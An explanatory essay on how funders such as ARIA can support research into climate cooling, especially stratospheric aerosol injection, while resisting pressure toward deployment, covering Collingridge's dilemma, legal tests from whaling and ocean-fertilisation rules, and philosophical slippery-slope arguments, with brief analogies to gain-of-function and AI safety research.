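# Keeping research on risky interventions separate from pressure to deploy them

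## Why some research is funded on the condition that it does not lead to use

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder sponsored by the British government, is spending £56.8 million on 22 projects that study ways of cooling the climate. Five of the projects include outdoor experiments. None of the money pays for deployment (using an intervention for its intended effect rather than to study it) or for research meant to facilitate it, according to ARIA's programme page, *Exploring Climate Cooling*. In reply to a request for information, ARIA added that the programme "does not support" deploying any of the approaches it studies. The government also does not favour deployment and has no plans for it, according to *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a briefing by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST).

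A funder can take this position on any intervention that people might one day need but would rather not use. Experiments that alter pathogens and some techniques meant to make advanced AI safer raise the same problem. Critics doubt that the position is stable because they fear that funding the research creates pressure to use the result.

ARIA's two statements are compatible if the knowledge is worth having whatever anyone later decides. In *Exploring Climate Cooling*, a progress report on the programme he directs, Symes (2026) weighs any risk in learning more against the risks of the at least 2.8 degrees of warming expected under current policies. He argues that without objective evidence, somebody could deploy a cooling technology with no meaningful public scrutiny. The evidence might also count against the technology. In *A note on the announcement of Exploring Climate Cooling R&D Creators*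 (2025), ARIA's Oversight Committee asked that any decision to develop, use or ban these approaches be based on as much information and as many perspectives as possible.

Another reason to fund such research is that others may use the technology. A government that will never cool the climate itself may have to respond to one that tries. Trish Lavery, whose ARIA-funded team wrote scenarios of such crises, remarks in ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) that even a country with no such ambitions "might want to know what it means if it's done to you". In one scenario, a state accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can check whether the accusation is true. *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* (Talati, 2025) describes Stardust Solutions, a start-up that has raised $60 million, is developing its own reflective particle and intends to sell the technology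 to governments. The company had offered no peer-reviewed research when Talati, who sits on ARIA's oversight committee, published the article. A government without independent research would have little to check the company's claims against.

These are all reasons to want the knowledge, but they don't show that a funder can stop other people from acting on it. ARIA requires its teams to publish their experimental data, so start-ups can read it too.

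### From computer model to deployment

Solar radiation modification (SRM) means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth to reduce warming. Its most studied form, stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI), would spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, much as a large volcanic eruption does. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines cooled the planet slightly and temporarily. SAI is a convenient example of the stages between a first idea and its use.

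Most of the work so far is modelling. Researchers add a layer of particles to a computer model of the climate and calculate how temperature and rainfall change under different assumptions. Models simplify, so researchers also measure how candidate particles behave in the laboratory and observe volcanoes, which naturally produce a roughly similar layer of particles. One ARIA team is building drones to fly through eruptions.

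Field tests come next. Some release no material. An ARIA project, for example, plans to carry milligrams of mineral dust into the stratosphere in a container aboard a glider, expose the dust to conditions there for hours or weeks, then bring all of it back for examination. For tests that do release material, POST puts small-scale experiments at between one kilogram and one ton, and intermediate ones at up to 1,000 tonnes. Talati points out that a release of about a kilogram is far less than an ordinary plane flight emits. Such tests let researchers observe processes that models and laboratory experiments reproduce poorly, such as how particles disperse and how they affect the chemistry of the air around them.

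In development, unlike research, engineers build sprayers, particles and aircraft that would perform reliably at scale, and they can do this without settling any question about the climate. SRM360, an organisation that publishes information about SRM, runs a tracker called *Outdoor experiments*. It lists scientific experiments, which advance understanding, separately from engineering experiments, which develop equipment or knowledge that could support deployment. In deployment, the last stage, the operator releases particles to cool the planet, and any data are a by-product.

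A project can take these stages out of order. Stardust was developing a product and lobbying the US government before it had published its science. The amount of material released also does not reliably indicate the stage, since a nozzle test may release less than an atmospheric chemistry experiment and still bring deployment closer.

### Cooling particles, altered viruses and AI safety techniques

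SAI attracts interest because it looks cheap, and POST describes it as cheaper, technically easier and better understood than other forms of SRM. Scientists have a reasonable idea of what it would do to the average global temperature, but they know much less about its regional effects, which are the subject of many of the fears about it. SAI could shift rainfall, disturb monsoons, and help some areas while exposing others to new risks. According to the Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification*, SRM could mask future warming but would not address greenhouse gas emissions, and the oceans would keep acidifying as those emissions continued.

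SAI particles stay in the atmosphere only briefly, so operators would have to keep replacing them. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* lists this long-term commitment among the arguments against field research. Stopping suddenly after many years would be dangerous because the warming that the particles had masked would arrive quickly, which climate scientists call termination shock. The shock depends on how much warming the particles are masking at the time, and SRM360 notes that abandoning a programme in its first year or two would not cause it. SAI would therefore be easy to give up at the beginning and harder to give up the longer it ran. This is a physical form of lock-in, the state in which a technology is so entrenched that abandoning it has become very difficult.

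Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is uncontroversial, but work that makes pathogens more dangerous is disputed. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses the best-known case, in which virologists tried to make highly lethal influenza viruses transmissible among mammals. Defenders say such work can show which genetic changes would let an animal virus spread among people, so that health agencies can watch for those changes in the wild and prepare vaccines early. Nobody proposes to release the altered virus. Deployment here would mean using the findings in surveillance or vaccine design, which few people object to. Critics fear that the virus could escape from the laboratory, or that somebody could use the published method to make a weapon. Research whose results can be used for both good and harm is called dual-use research.

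An AI safety-relevant intervention is a technique, test or policy tool that people study because it might reduce the risks of advanced AI, and whose study or use may carry risks of its own. Three examples give an idea of the range:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training technique. People rate a language model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers that they prefer. This can teach a model to refuse harmful requests. It also makes the model a better product, so a company has a commercial reason to adopt it whether or not the safety questions are settled.
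- In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers try to get a model to do something harmful, such as breaking into a practice computer system, to find out whether it can. Doing this well means learning how to draw the ability out of the model, which an attacker would also like to know.
- Some researchers study mechanisms in AI chips that would let a government verify how a company is using them. Whoever controlled the mechanism might gain a good deal of power over other people's computing.

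Moving from research to deployment takes much more in some of these fields than in others. Deploying SAI would require aircraft or balloons, a supply of particles and somebody willing to face the diplomatic consequences. An AI company that develops a new training method can apply it to its own models the same week.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Genus and Stirling quote his statement of it in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early in a technology's life, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are apparent, control has become costly and slow.

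A new technology's effects are hard to predict because early designs change quickly, and many consequences appear only after people have bought it in quantity and changed their habits around it. Meanwhile, it becomes harder to change as it gains makers, owners and employees with an interest in its continuing. In Parson's example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up.

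Research can provide knowledge early that would otherwise come late, which is the best argument for funding it. But a research programme also brings jobs, equipment, patents and reputations, and so begins to create a group of people who would lose something if the work stopped. A funder who pays for study but refuses to pay for deployment is trying to get the knowledge without creating that group.

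Collingridge advised keeping several options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. He argued that many small units make it easier to change course than a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. ARIA's choice to study more than one cooling approach fits this advice, but SAI that had run for decades would fit it poorly, because nobody could quickly correct the decision to use it.

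It is debatable how binding the dilemma is. Parson thinks experience refutes its strongest version, since industrial countries have brought a good deal of pollution under control, often because a new technology did harm through materials that scientists already understood. He also finds that risks from research itself are comparatively easy to manage, because public agencies control much of the funding, reviewers see proposals in advance, and researchers form small networks where they can debate the issues. His examples are the influenza experiments, particle colliders that a few physicists feared might destroy the Earth, and the first experiments that spliced DNA from different organisms, which biologists suspended and then resumed under rules agreed at the 1975 Asilomar conference. The splicing and collider experiments went ahead without catastrophe, but Parson concedes that this may have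 been luck, because nobody could estimate the risks with any confidence.

Parson's reassurance does not cover deployment. He counts climate engineering among the hard cases because much of the danger depends on how governments and the public respond to the mere availability of the technology. He also groups it with AI among technologies so loosely defined that one name covers activities with very different risks. A review panel can judge whether a balloon flight is safe much more easily than it can predict what a finance ministry will do with the results ten years later.

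Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, question Collingridge's assumption that science is easier to control than the market. They argue that much research now pursues practical purposes from the start, and that the old boundary between basic science and application has blurred. That makes the position of a funder like ARIA harder to maintain. But it also means people can debate a project's purpose at the outset, long before anyone knows its effects.

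### Three worries about the research

Objections to research on risky interventions tend to run together three different worries. All of them appear in POST's account of SRM.

Critics who make the slippery slope argument hold that society should stop or restrict some research because it would lead to objectionable deployment. *Towards legitimacy of the solar geoengineering research enterprise* gives the reasoning behind it: investment creates momentum, and researchers have in the past become advocates for the technologies they work on, so deployment grows more likely regardless of what the research reveals about its risks and benefits. The critics would have much less to object to if people used an intervention because good evidence had persuaded them that it was safe and fair. Their concern is institutional momentum, the tendency of a programme to move towards deployment whether or not anyone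 has answered the objections.

Moral hazard is a separate matter. The term comes from insurance, and *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the 'moral hazard' argument* illustrates it with a shopkeeper who is well insured against theft and so takes less care to lock up at night. In climate policy, the fear is that the prospect of artificial cooling will weaken efforts to cut emissions. The expectation of a remedy could have this effect even if nobody ever deployed one. A comparable worry in AI would be that a developer trains riskier systems because it expects safety researchers to find a fix in time.

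The research itself can also cause harm, for example, if a virus escapes or an outdoor release damages something nearby. This risk varies enormously between fields. It dominates the debate over altered pathogens, but it is small for an experiment that releases a kilogram of particles into the stratosphere.

People can object to an experiment they consider safe. SPICE was a British project that planned an outdoor test of equipment for SAI. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* reports that the project's stakeholders largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk, but also that it was contentious. One said of the trial that "it was being done for a reason, and the reason is risky". They distinguished between the safety of the test and concerns about its purpose, though people with a stake in a single project may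 not share the views of the wider public.

Each of these risks needs a different remedy. An environmental assessment can show that a test will hurt nobody, but it does not address the fear of deployment. A ban on deployment would not contain a virus in a laboratory. Neither would stop a government from using the promise of cooling as an excuse to delay emissions cuts. The obvious safeguard against that is a firm commitment to the cuts.

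The following sections are mainly about pressure to deploy. They cover harm from research where the two overlap, as when a field test grows so large that it begins to have the effects of deployment, or when an experiment creates the pathogen that people fear.

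## Where research ends and deployment begins

Any funder that takes ARIA's position needs a way to tell research from deployment. Courts, treaty negotiators and scientists have proposed four tests, based on the work's purpose, its scale, its setting, and whether anybody profits from it. The same project can count as research under one test and deployment under another.

### Purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, separates permitted from forbidden work by its purpose. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Lawyers call this test of purpose the general purpose criterion. Because the treaty does not list banned organisms,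 it also covers pathogens that nobody had made or discovered in 1972.

The Biological Weapons Convention's criterion of purpose leaves plenty of room for dispute. Article I does not mention research, and defensive research into how an attacker might spread a pathogen involves much the same work as planning the attack. Quantity is some evidence of purpose, since a vaccine trial needs far less of an agent than an arsenal does. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous weapons programme behind civilian institutes for years after joining. A rule based on purpose needs somebody who can examine the work and infer its purpose.

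The International Court of Justice (ICJ) had to decide where research ends in a case about whaling. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling, but the underlying treaty exempts whales killed "for purposes of scientific research" under a permit from the whalers' own government. Japan dropped its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and began a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)* (2014), this programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with annual targets of 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales and no end date. Australia took Japan to court over JARPA II.

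The judges asked whether JARPA II involved scientific research, and whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives. They declined to define scientific research and did not adopt Australia's four proposed criteria, which included peer review. An official's other motives, such as keeping a whaling fleet in work, would not disqualify the programme, but the research objectives alone had to justify the number of whales killed. Selling the meat did not disqualify it either, because the treaty allows that. However, Japan could not fund the research by killing more whales than the research needed.

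The judges accepted that JARPA II could broadly count as scientific research, but found that its catch targets did not follow from its objectives. The minke target was about double that of the earlier programme, although the two programmes' aims largely overlapped. Japan had also launched JARPA II before the commission's scientists had finished reviewing the earlier programme. By Japan's own calculations, the targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to yield the information it wanted. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing.

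The actual catch departed from the plan. The whalers took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13. Over seven seasons they took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. Japan changed neither the objectives nor the targets and said it could get meaningful results from the much smaller catch, which suggested that the targets had been too high from the start. After taking about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite two peer-reviewed papers, neither related to the programme's objectives. By twelve votes to four, the court held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them.

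The court only had to find that the research could not account for the killing, which is much easier to show than that JARPA II was a commercial hunt in disguise. Judge Yusuf, one of the four dissenters, thought this reasoning seriously flawed (*Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*). He did not see how a programme could be scientific research while its permits were not for purposes of research, and he held that reviewing a research plan was a job for the whaling commission's scientific committee. He has a point, since badly designed research is still research. But if reviewers could infer nothing from bad design, they would have to accept any activity that came with a research plan.

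The same method would work in other fields. A reviewer could ask whether a proposed release of particles is larger than the scientific question needs, whether an indoor experiment would answer it, and whether the researchers have revised their plan in light of their results. Whaling was a favourable case, though, because whales are easy to count and Japan had published its sample sizes. The remedy was also slow, since Australia filed its case after five seasons of JARPA II and the judgment took almost four more years. The court left Japan free to issue permits for other programmes. Japan began a smaller one in the Antarctic in 2015, then left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

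### Scale

A rule based on purpose can treat two physically identical acts differently. In *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, Parson and Keith (2013) observed that some proposed cooling experiments would disturb the environment less than a single aircraft flight, a fish farm or a sewage outfall. Strict controls on the experiment alone would be hard to enforce and would give researchers a reason to conceal its purpose. Parson and Keith therefore proposed regulating experiments by size. Keith disclosed that he had an interest in the outcome because he was planning a stratospheric experiment.

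Their unit is radiative forcing, the change in the balance between the energy that the Earth takes in from the sun and the energy that it sends back to space, in watts per square metre (W/m²). They suggested two thresholds for solar methods, both averaged over the whole planet and a full year:

- Above about 10⁻² W/m², a moratorium would apply. Scientists would declare that interventions this large serve no present scientific purpose, and governments would undertake not to conduct, fund or allow them.
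- Below about 10⁻⁶ W/m², worthwhile research could go ahead. Researchers would have to register their plans in advance, publish their results in full, and follow an agreed set of safety rules wherever they worked.

Parson explains in Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) that the upper figure is about a hundredth of the forcing humans have caused, and close to the smallest change that a decade or so of climate monitoring could detect.

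Averaging allows experiments that are intense but brief. If researchers dimmed sunlight by 10 W/m² over an area slightly smaller than Wales, they would reach the lower threshold for the year after one day.

The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo gives a rough way to convert the thresholds into quantities of material. It put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the resulting haze produced a peak forcing of about 3 W/m², or roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷ W/m² per tonne. The table applies this ratio to the release sizes that POST uses to describe small and intermediate experiments.

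| Sulphur dioxide released in a year | Approximate forcing (W/m²) | Against the thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilogram | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | One five-thousandth of the lower threshold |
| 1 tonne | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | One fifth of the lower threshold |
| 1,000 tonnes | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 200 times the lower threshold, one fiftieth of the upper |

By this calculation, the lower threshold corresponds to about 5 tonnes a year and the upper one to about 50,000. The ratio could easily be wrong by a factor of five. A small release may form finer particles than a volcano does, and these reflect more light per tonne, while material released low in the stratosphere falls out sooner. An error of that size could move the one-tonne release up to the lower threshold, but it would not move the other two across either threshold.

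Small experiments mostly fall in the range that Parson and Keith would permit, but a 1,000-tonne release falls between their thresholds, where they proposed no rule. They left this gap deliberately because the governance questions there are hard, and because they expected experiments of that size to have little scientific value and so thought it unlikely that anyone would try one soon. POST now describes releases of up to 1,000 tonnes as a category of experiment, so the gap may matter more than it did in 2013.

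Hamilton (2013), in *Geoengineering*, doubted that there was any deadlock to end, because he saw no rival camps with well-developed proposals. He also objected to Parson and Keith presenting their plan as the middle way between two extremes. The Overshoot Commission, an international panel on the risks of exceeding climate targets, later recommended a moratorium with its own high threshold. Legal Planet's *The Overshoot Commission Addresses Geoengineering* notes that every outdoor experiment now being considered is many orders of magnitude below that threshold.

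All current experiments pass this threshold so easily that it gives researchers a good deal of protection but restrains almost nobody today. Regulation would also still depend on purpose. Parson and Keith want even the smallest experiments to appear in a public registry, while an airline whose aircraft emit more would have nothing to register, so someone still has to decide which flights are research into cooling the planet.

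### Can anyone test SAI without deploying it?

At the largest scale, a test may be no different from deployment. Alan Robock and colleagues argued in *A Test for Geoengineering?* (2010) that nobody can test stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) in the atmosphere without implementing it at full scale.

Part of their argument is that a small release shows what droplets form in clean air, but not how droplets would grow in a real deployment. Aircraft would keep adding sulphur to an existing cloud, and much of it would end up on droplets already there and make them larger. Larger droplets reflect less sunlight per tonne and fall out sooner, so their growth determines how much material an operator would need. To observe that growth, researchers would have to inject material into an existing cloud, which would not stay in one place.

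Temperature and rainfall vary so much from year to year that researchers could not detect the effects of a weak climate forcing. They would need a large one, kept up for about a decade. An experiment on this scale would amount to deployment for the people living under it, and Robock and colleagues warned that it could disrupt food production.

*Can we test geoengineering?* (2011), a reply by Douglas MacMynowski and colleagues, used a climate model to argue that a forcing smaller than full deployment could reveal part of the climate's response, although a weaker or shorter test would leave more uncertainty. Parson and Keith argue instead that much useful research concerns physical and chemical processes and has a trivial effect on the environment. Keith's planned experiment, for example, would have studied how particles destroy ozone. Researchers can also study volcanic eruptions, but an eruption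 is a single pulse that fades within a few years, so it is a poor guide to decades of steady injection.

These replies establish that researchers can learn a good deal without deploying SAI, but not that anyone can find out beforehand what it would do to the monsoon. Parson and Keith in effect concede much of Robock's point by setting their upper threshold at the level where a global response becomes barely detectable. A government that respected their moratorium would have to decide whether to deploy SAI based on models, small experiments and past eruptions.

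If the people running a solar geoengineering program started with a small forcing and raised it each year while scientists watched the results, they could describe the first few years as either a test or a deployment. It would matter more whether they were prepared to stop while termination shock was still a minor danger.

### Setting and profit

An experiment's location is usually easier to establish than its purpose. Modelling and laboratory work release nothing into the environment. According to POST, outdoor research involves new or elevated risks and worries both scientists and the public more. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity relied on setting when they called for restraint on geoengineering but exempted small studies in controlled settings.

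The most detailed international rules concern the sea, and they take into account an activity's setting, purpose and potential for profit. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, oversees two treaties on dumping waste at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996. Their members began to consider ocean fertilisation, which means adding iron or other nutrients to seawater so that plankton bloom and absorb carbon dioxide. LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering* reports that several American start-ups had announced plans to do this and sell carbon credits.

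In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and Protocol resolved that ocean fertilisation should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a framework for judging which projects qualify (IMO, *Marine geoengineering*). A 2013 amendment to the Protocol makes the same distinction (IMO, *Resolution LP.4(8)*).

The amendment applies when somebody places matter into the sea from a ship, aircraft, platform or other structure, so it doesn't cover an experiment in a tank on land. It defines ocean fertilisation as any activity whose principal aim is to stimulate the growth of plankton and other primary producers. Conventional fish farming is exempt, but any other activity that meets the definition is banned unless a government assesses it as legitimate scientific research and issues a permit.

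To qualify, applicants must state their hypotheses and explain why they could not reasonably get the answers by other methods. They must submit to peer review, commit to publishing the results, and have the money for the whole programme before they start. The government must consult countries that the experiment might affect, and must refuse the permit if it lacks the information to judge the likely effects. Many of these requirements resemble the questions the judges asked about Japan's whaling programme, but here applicants must satisfy them before the work begins.

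Research that passes may still serve deployment. The amendment expressly recognises studies of how well a technique would work for geoengineering.

Under the rule on money, economic interests must not influence the design, conduct or outcomes of the experiment, and there should be no financial or economic gain "arising directly from the experiment or its outcomes". The rule allows payment for services in support of the experiment and "future financial impacts of patented technology". A shipowner can therefore charge for the use of a vessel. A company presumably could not sell credits for the carbon its trial removed, but it could patent the method, run the trial, and earn money from the patent later. This exception is large because a company with a patent has a strong financial reason to want a favourable result. Keith held his own planned experiment to a stricter standard, with public funding,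 open data and no patents.

The parties have not agreed on what the rule means. IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*, which they issued in 2025, lists reaching a common interpretation among the remaining tasks.

The amendment is not in force. Two thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept it, which means 37 of the 55 parties counted in IMO's *LC 46 LP 19* (2024). By 2025, IMO listed nine acceptances. Until the amendment takes effect, the resolutions of 2008 and 2010 continue to apply, as IMO's *LC 45 LP 18* explains, but they lack the binding force of a treaty amendment.

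A 2012 project illustrates the difference. Funded by a Haida village in western Canada, it spread 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean, hoping to restore salmon stocks and earn carbon credits. It lacked adequate measurements and controls, and the Canadian authorities apparently did not know about it. Parson and Keith conclude that it still broke no international law. Because the money came from people who hoped for those returns, no scientific funder reviewed the plan.

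In October 2026 the parties adopted frameworks for assessing research into three methods: ocean fertilisation, adding alkaline substances so that seawater absorbs more carbon dioxide, and sinking plant matter to store carbon. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that the frameworks help governments decide case by case whether a project is legitimate research. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) reports that they do not give commercial projects general authorisation. The guidance is becoming more detailed, but the binding rule was still 28 acceptances short of entering into force in 2025.

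### Make Sunsets and its cooling credits

Make Sunsets, a Californian start-up, began launching balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico and the United States in 2022. It sells "cooling credits" for the launches to companies and individuals. In response, the Mexican government announced a ban on solar geoengineering over its territory. By February 2026 the company claimed to have launched 213 balloons, according to LatestLY. SilverLining, a non-profit that works on near-term climate risks, considers the quantities of sulphur dioxide too small to have any measurable benefit.

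The arithmetic supports SilverLining. If every balloon had carried as much as 10 kilograms and the company had launched all of them in a single year, the total would be about two tonnes, less than half the lower threshold. Make Sunsets' releases are small enough to count as a modest experiment, but their purpose makes them deployment, since the company releases the gas to cool the planet and customers pay for the cooling. It would also fail a rule on profit like the London Protocol's, which covers only the sea.

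The company is building a market for cooling, with customers and revenue, before anyone has decided whether the planet should be cooled. That is cause for concern even though its work has no measurable effect and calling it deployment may seem pedantic. Parson and Keith predicted in 2013 that adventurers would keep appearing with scientifically weak schemes, and that each one, however tiny, would strengthen the case for broad bans that also stop careful research.

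Yanai Yedvab, chief executive of Stardust, the start-up developing its own reflective particle, told reporters that the company would do no outdoor testing for now, so criteria based on an experiment's scale and setting do not yet apply to it. But the company intends to patent the particle, and Yedvab wants the research and engineering to be complete in case governments decide in ten years that they need to deploy. Keith thinks competition between private companies works well for products that are easy to test, but he is much more sceptical of private money in a field where "the whole issue is trust".

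### What each test misses

A purpose test fails when somebody else puts honest research to use, because the researchers never intended deployment. It is also hard to apply when purposes are mixed. An AI developer that tries out a safety technique on a model it sells may sincerely want both knowledge and a better product.

Scale thresholds miss engineering work such as nozzle tests, and they can also miss the combined effect of many small experiments. Ten thousand experiments in one year, each at Parson and Keith's lower threshold, would together reach the upper one, so somebody would have to keep a running total. Scale matters little for an altered virus, because a single infected laboratory worker could start an outbreak.

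A test based on where work takes place misses anything that can be developed indoors, including Stardust's particle. The test is weakest for AI, because a company can use a system inside its own organisation without releasing it, a practice known as internal deployment.

Rules about profit don't cover governments, because a state that cooled the planet for its own security would have no credits to sell. They also don't cover researchers whose careers depend on a technology's success, but they may cover a company that only wants to sell better instruments for measuring the stratosphere.

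Combining the tests, as the London Protocol does, closes some of these gaps. But a publicly funded modelling study of stratospheric aerosol injection would pass all four tests and still be useful to a government that had decided to deploy it.

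## The argument that research leads to deployment

A research programme can make deployment more likely even if everybody involved is honest and nobody profits from it. Some critics conclude that scientists should not study SAI at all. In its simplest form, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- Research into SAI will lead to deployment.
- Deploying SAI would be wrong.
- Therefore, people should not research SAI.

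Philosophers disagree about how strong the two premises need to be and whether the evidence supports them.

### Jamieson's reluctant support for research

The philosopher Dale Jamieson set out much of the reasoning in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996), when scientists discussed climate engineering mostly in the corridors of their meetings. He proposed four conditions for any project that deliberately changes the climate. It must be technically feasible, have reliably predictable consequences, produce results that are socially and economically preferable to the alternatives, and not seriously and systematically violate important ethical principles, such as democratic decision-making. Jamieson concluded that nobody could yet meet these conditions. He also doubted that a process representing everyone on Earth would ever authorise such a project, but he thought the leaders who were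 avoiding emissions cuts might go ahead anyway if it suited them.

He still reluctantly supported research, because deliberately changing the climate might one day be the lesser of two evils. He worried that research would take money from other science and from efforts to prevent warming. His most serious concern was that research often leads to development without anyone deciding whether it should.

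Jamieson gave two reasons for this. One is a cultural assumption that "if something can be done it should be done", which makes opponents of a technology look like enemies of progress. The other is that a research programme creates a community of researchers who act as an interest group. They are also the experts and often promise a great deal, so officials find it hard to reject their advice. He had seen this in medicine, where he had written about the artificial heart.

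The cultural assumption is hard to test because people forget the technologies that nobody built. The claim about researchers is more specific, and a funder can act on it. Jamieson wanted ethical review at every step, including decisions about what to study, how urgently, and with how much money. His model was the Human Genome Project, which spent 4 to 6 per cent of its budget on ethical, legal and social studies.

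### Callies's objections

Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?*, separates a modest version of the argument from a decisive one. Both assume that research will lead to deployment. The modest version's moral premise is only that there are serious reasons not to deploy SAI. Callies agrees that there are, including harmful side effects and the arrogance of trying to manage the climate. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may also be serious reasons in favour. A surgeon, for example, has a serious reason not to cut a patient open but may still be right to operate.

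In the decisive version of the argument, the reasons against deployment outweigh all the reasons for it. The conclusion would follow if both premises were true, but Callies doubts both.

He disputes the causal premise by pointing out that only about one in nine drug compounds gets from research to development. Regulators stop some of the others because they are unsafe. This is good evidence that research can end in a refusal, but drug regulators have the power to refuse, whereas Callies found no body overseeing geoengineering research at all. The figure also describes single compounds, and a company that studied nine, each with an independent one-in-nine chance, would have about a 65 per cent chance of developing at least one. A funder that studies several ways of cooling the planet may likewise expect most to fail and still end up with one that works.

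Callies's other example of a technology that was developed but not used is South Africa's nuclear bomb. South Africa spent about two decades producing a working bomb, then abandoned the programme and dismantled its weapons. This shows that a government can turn back very late, even after spending a great deal. However, South Africa did so as the Cold War and white minority rule were ending, so its original reasons for wanting the bomb had largely disappeared. A government can also use a nuclear weapon as a threat without exploding it, so it is debatable whether South Africa's bombs count as undeployed.

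Callies accepts that there are decisive reasons not to deploy SAI now, because people know too little about its effects. He doubts that anyone can say the same about every future situation, including one in which climate change has become much worse. Finding out whether there would be decisive reasons against deployment in those situations may require the research that critics want to stop.

This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know that SAI would always be wrong, but a weaker one to someone who fears that governments would deploy it whatever the research found. Callies takes that fear seriously enough to want regulation. One of his suggestions, which he credits to David Keith, Edward Parson and Granger Morgan, is to pay one team to develop the best possible system and another to find its faults.

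### Decisions that ignore the evidence

Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, agrees that Callies's objections succeed against the argument as Callies states it, but thinks it can be stated better. Jamieson wrote that technologies often seem to move "inexorably" towards deployment. Andow finds it hard to take such claims literally and thinks a charitable reader should look for a more plausible worry behind them.

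He finds it in institutional momentum. The process that leads from research to a decision may not be sensitive enough to moral reasons against deployment. This can happen because nobody gathers the relevant information, or because the decision-makers give it too little weight.

Suppose a ten-year programme might find either that SAI would badly weaken the monsoon or that it would not. A government that is 30 per cent likely to deploy SAI after good news and 1 per cent likely after bad news is responding to the evidence. If the likelihood is 10 per cent whatever the programme finds, the government's decision does not respond to the evidence. On Andow's account, this second case is the worrying one, even though the government will probably never deploy SAI. Callies's examples of abandoned technologies do not remove this worry, because people can abandon technologies often and still do so for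 the wrong reasons.

Andow restates the argument as follows:

1. There is a credible threat that a serious, unregulated research programme will create this kind of momentum and that catastrophe will result.
2. The appropriate response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, including not doing the thing that creates the threat.
3. People should therefore take precautions, and should not set up such a programme unless they can regulate it effectively.

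This argument doesn't rule out research, and it doesn't require anyone to show that research will lead to deployment or that deployment would always be wrong. Callies and Andow both want regulation and differ mainly over who has to prove what. Callies expects critics to support their two premises before they stop research. Andow's version would require a programme's supporters to show that their institutions could act on bad news.

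Andow does not defend the precautionary principle, which is controversial, or argue that the threat from any particular programme is credible. He says whether it is credible depends on what kind of research people have in mind. Judging that requires knowing how a programme could make officials less responsive to evidence.

### Where momentum comes from

Research can create momentum toward deployment by making a technology cheap enough to reach people who will ignore the objections. Doctors use ultrasound to check on a pregnancy, but cheap scanners also let parents learn the sex of a fetus. India outlawed testing for that purpose in 1994. Many families continued to abort girls, and the number of girls under seven for every 1,000 boys fell from 945 in 1991 to 927 in 2001. A ban on one use of a technology is hard to enforce once the equipment is widespread. Research on aircraft and sprayers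 could make stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) cheaper, whereas another climate model would hardly change its price.

People also dislike abandoning something they have paid for. Britain and France kept funding Concorde, their supersonic airliner, long after it was clear that airlines would buy very few. This effect has limits. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993 after the government had spent about $2 billion on it.

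Familiarity can weaken objections too. McKinnon, in *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in?* (2019), credits Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, with making solar radiation modification (SRM) a respectable subject for scientists in 2006. Politicians then took it up. *Confronting the crisis*, a study of American climate politics, counts two US policy documents dealing with climate engineering in 2008, twelve in 2009, eight in 2018 and 29 in 2019. Talati says the subject has moved from the margins and become both more visible and more contested. But officials may discuss a technology in order to ban it, as Mexico's did after the Make Sunsets launches. Normalisation helps deployment only if people stop objecting, and growing attention has so far brought more objections.

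Research can also shift power towards the people who do it. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, began because physicists feared that Germany would build one. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany would not, Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed. In June 1945, some physicists on the project urged a demonstration in an uninhabited place. Soon afterwards, a panel of four of its senior physicists advised the US government that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. The wartime government might well have used the bomb whatever its scientists said, but it relied for technical advice on people who had spent years building the weapon.

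Funding creates groups with a vested interest in deployment well before there is a weapon or a product. Andow cites the legal scholar Albert Lin's warning that even basic and safe research can create a scientific lobby for deployment. Opponents also organise. Stelzer's presentation on the idea of a slippery slope in climate engineering lists both vested interests and opposition from society among the factors that influence the slope.

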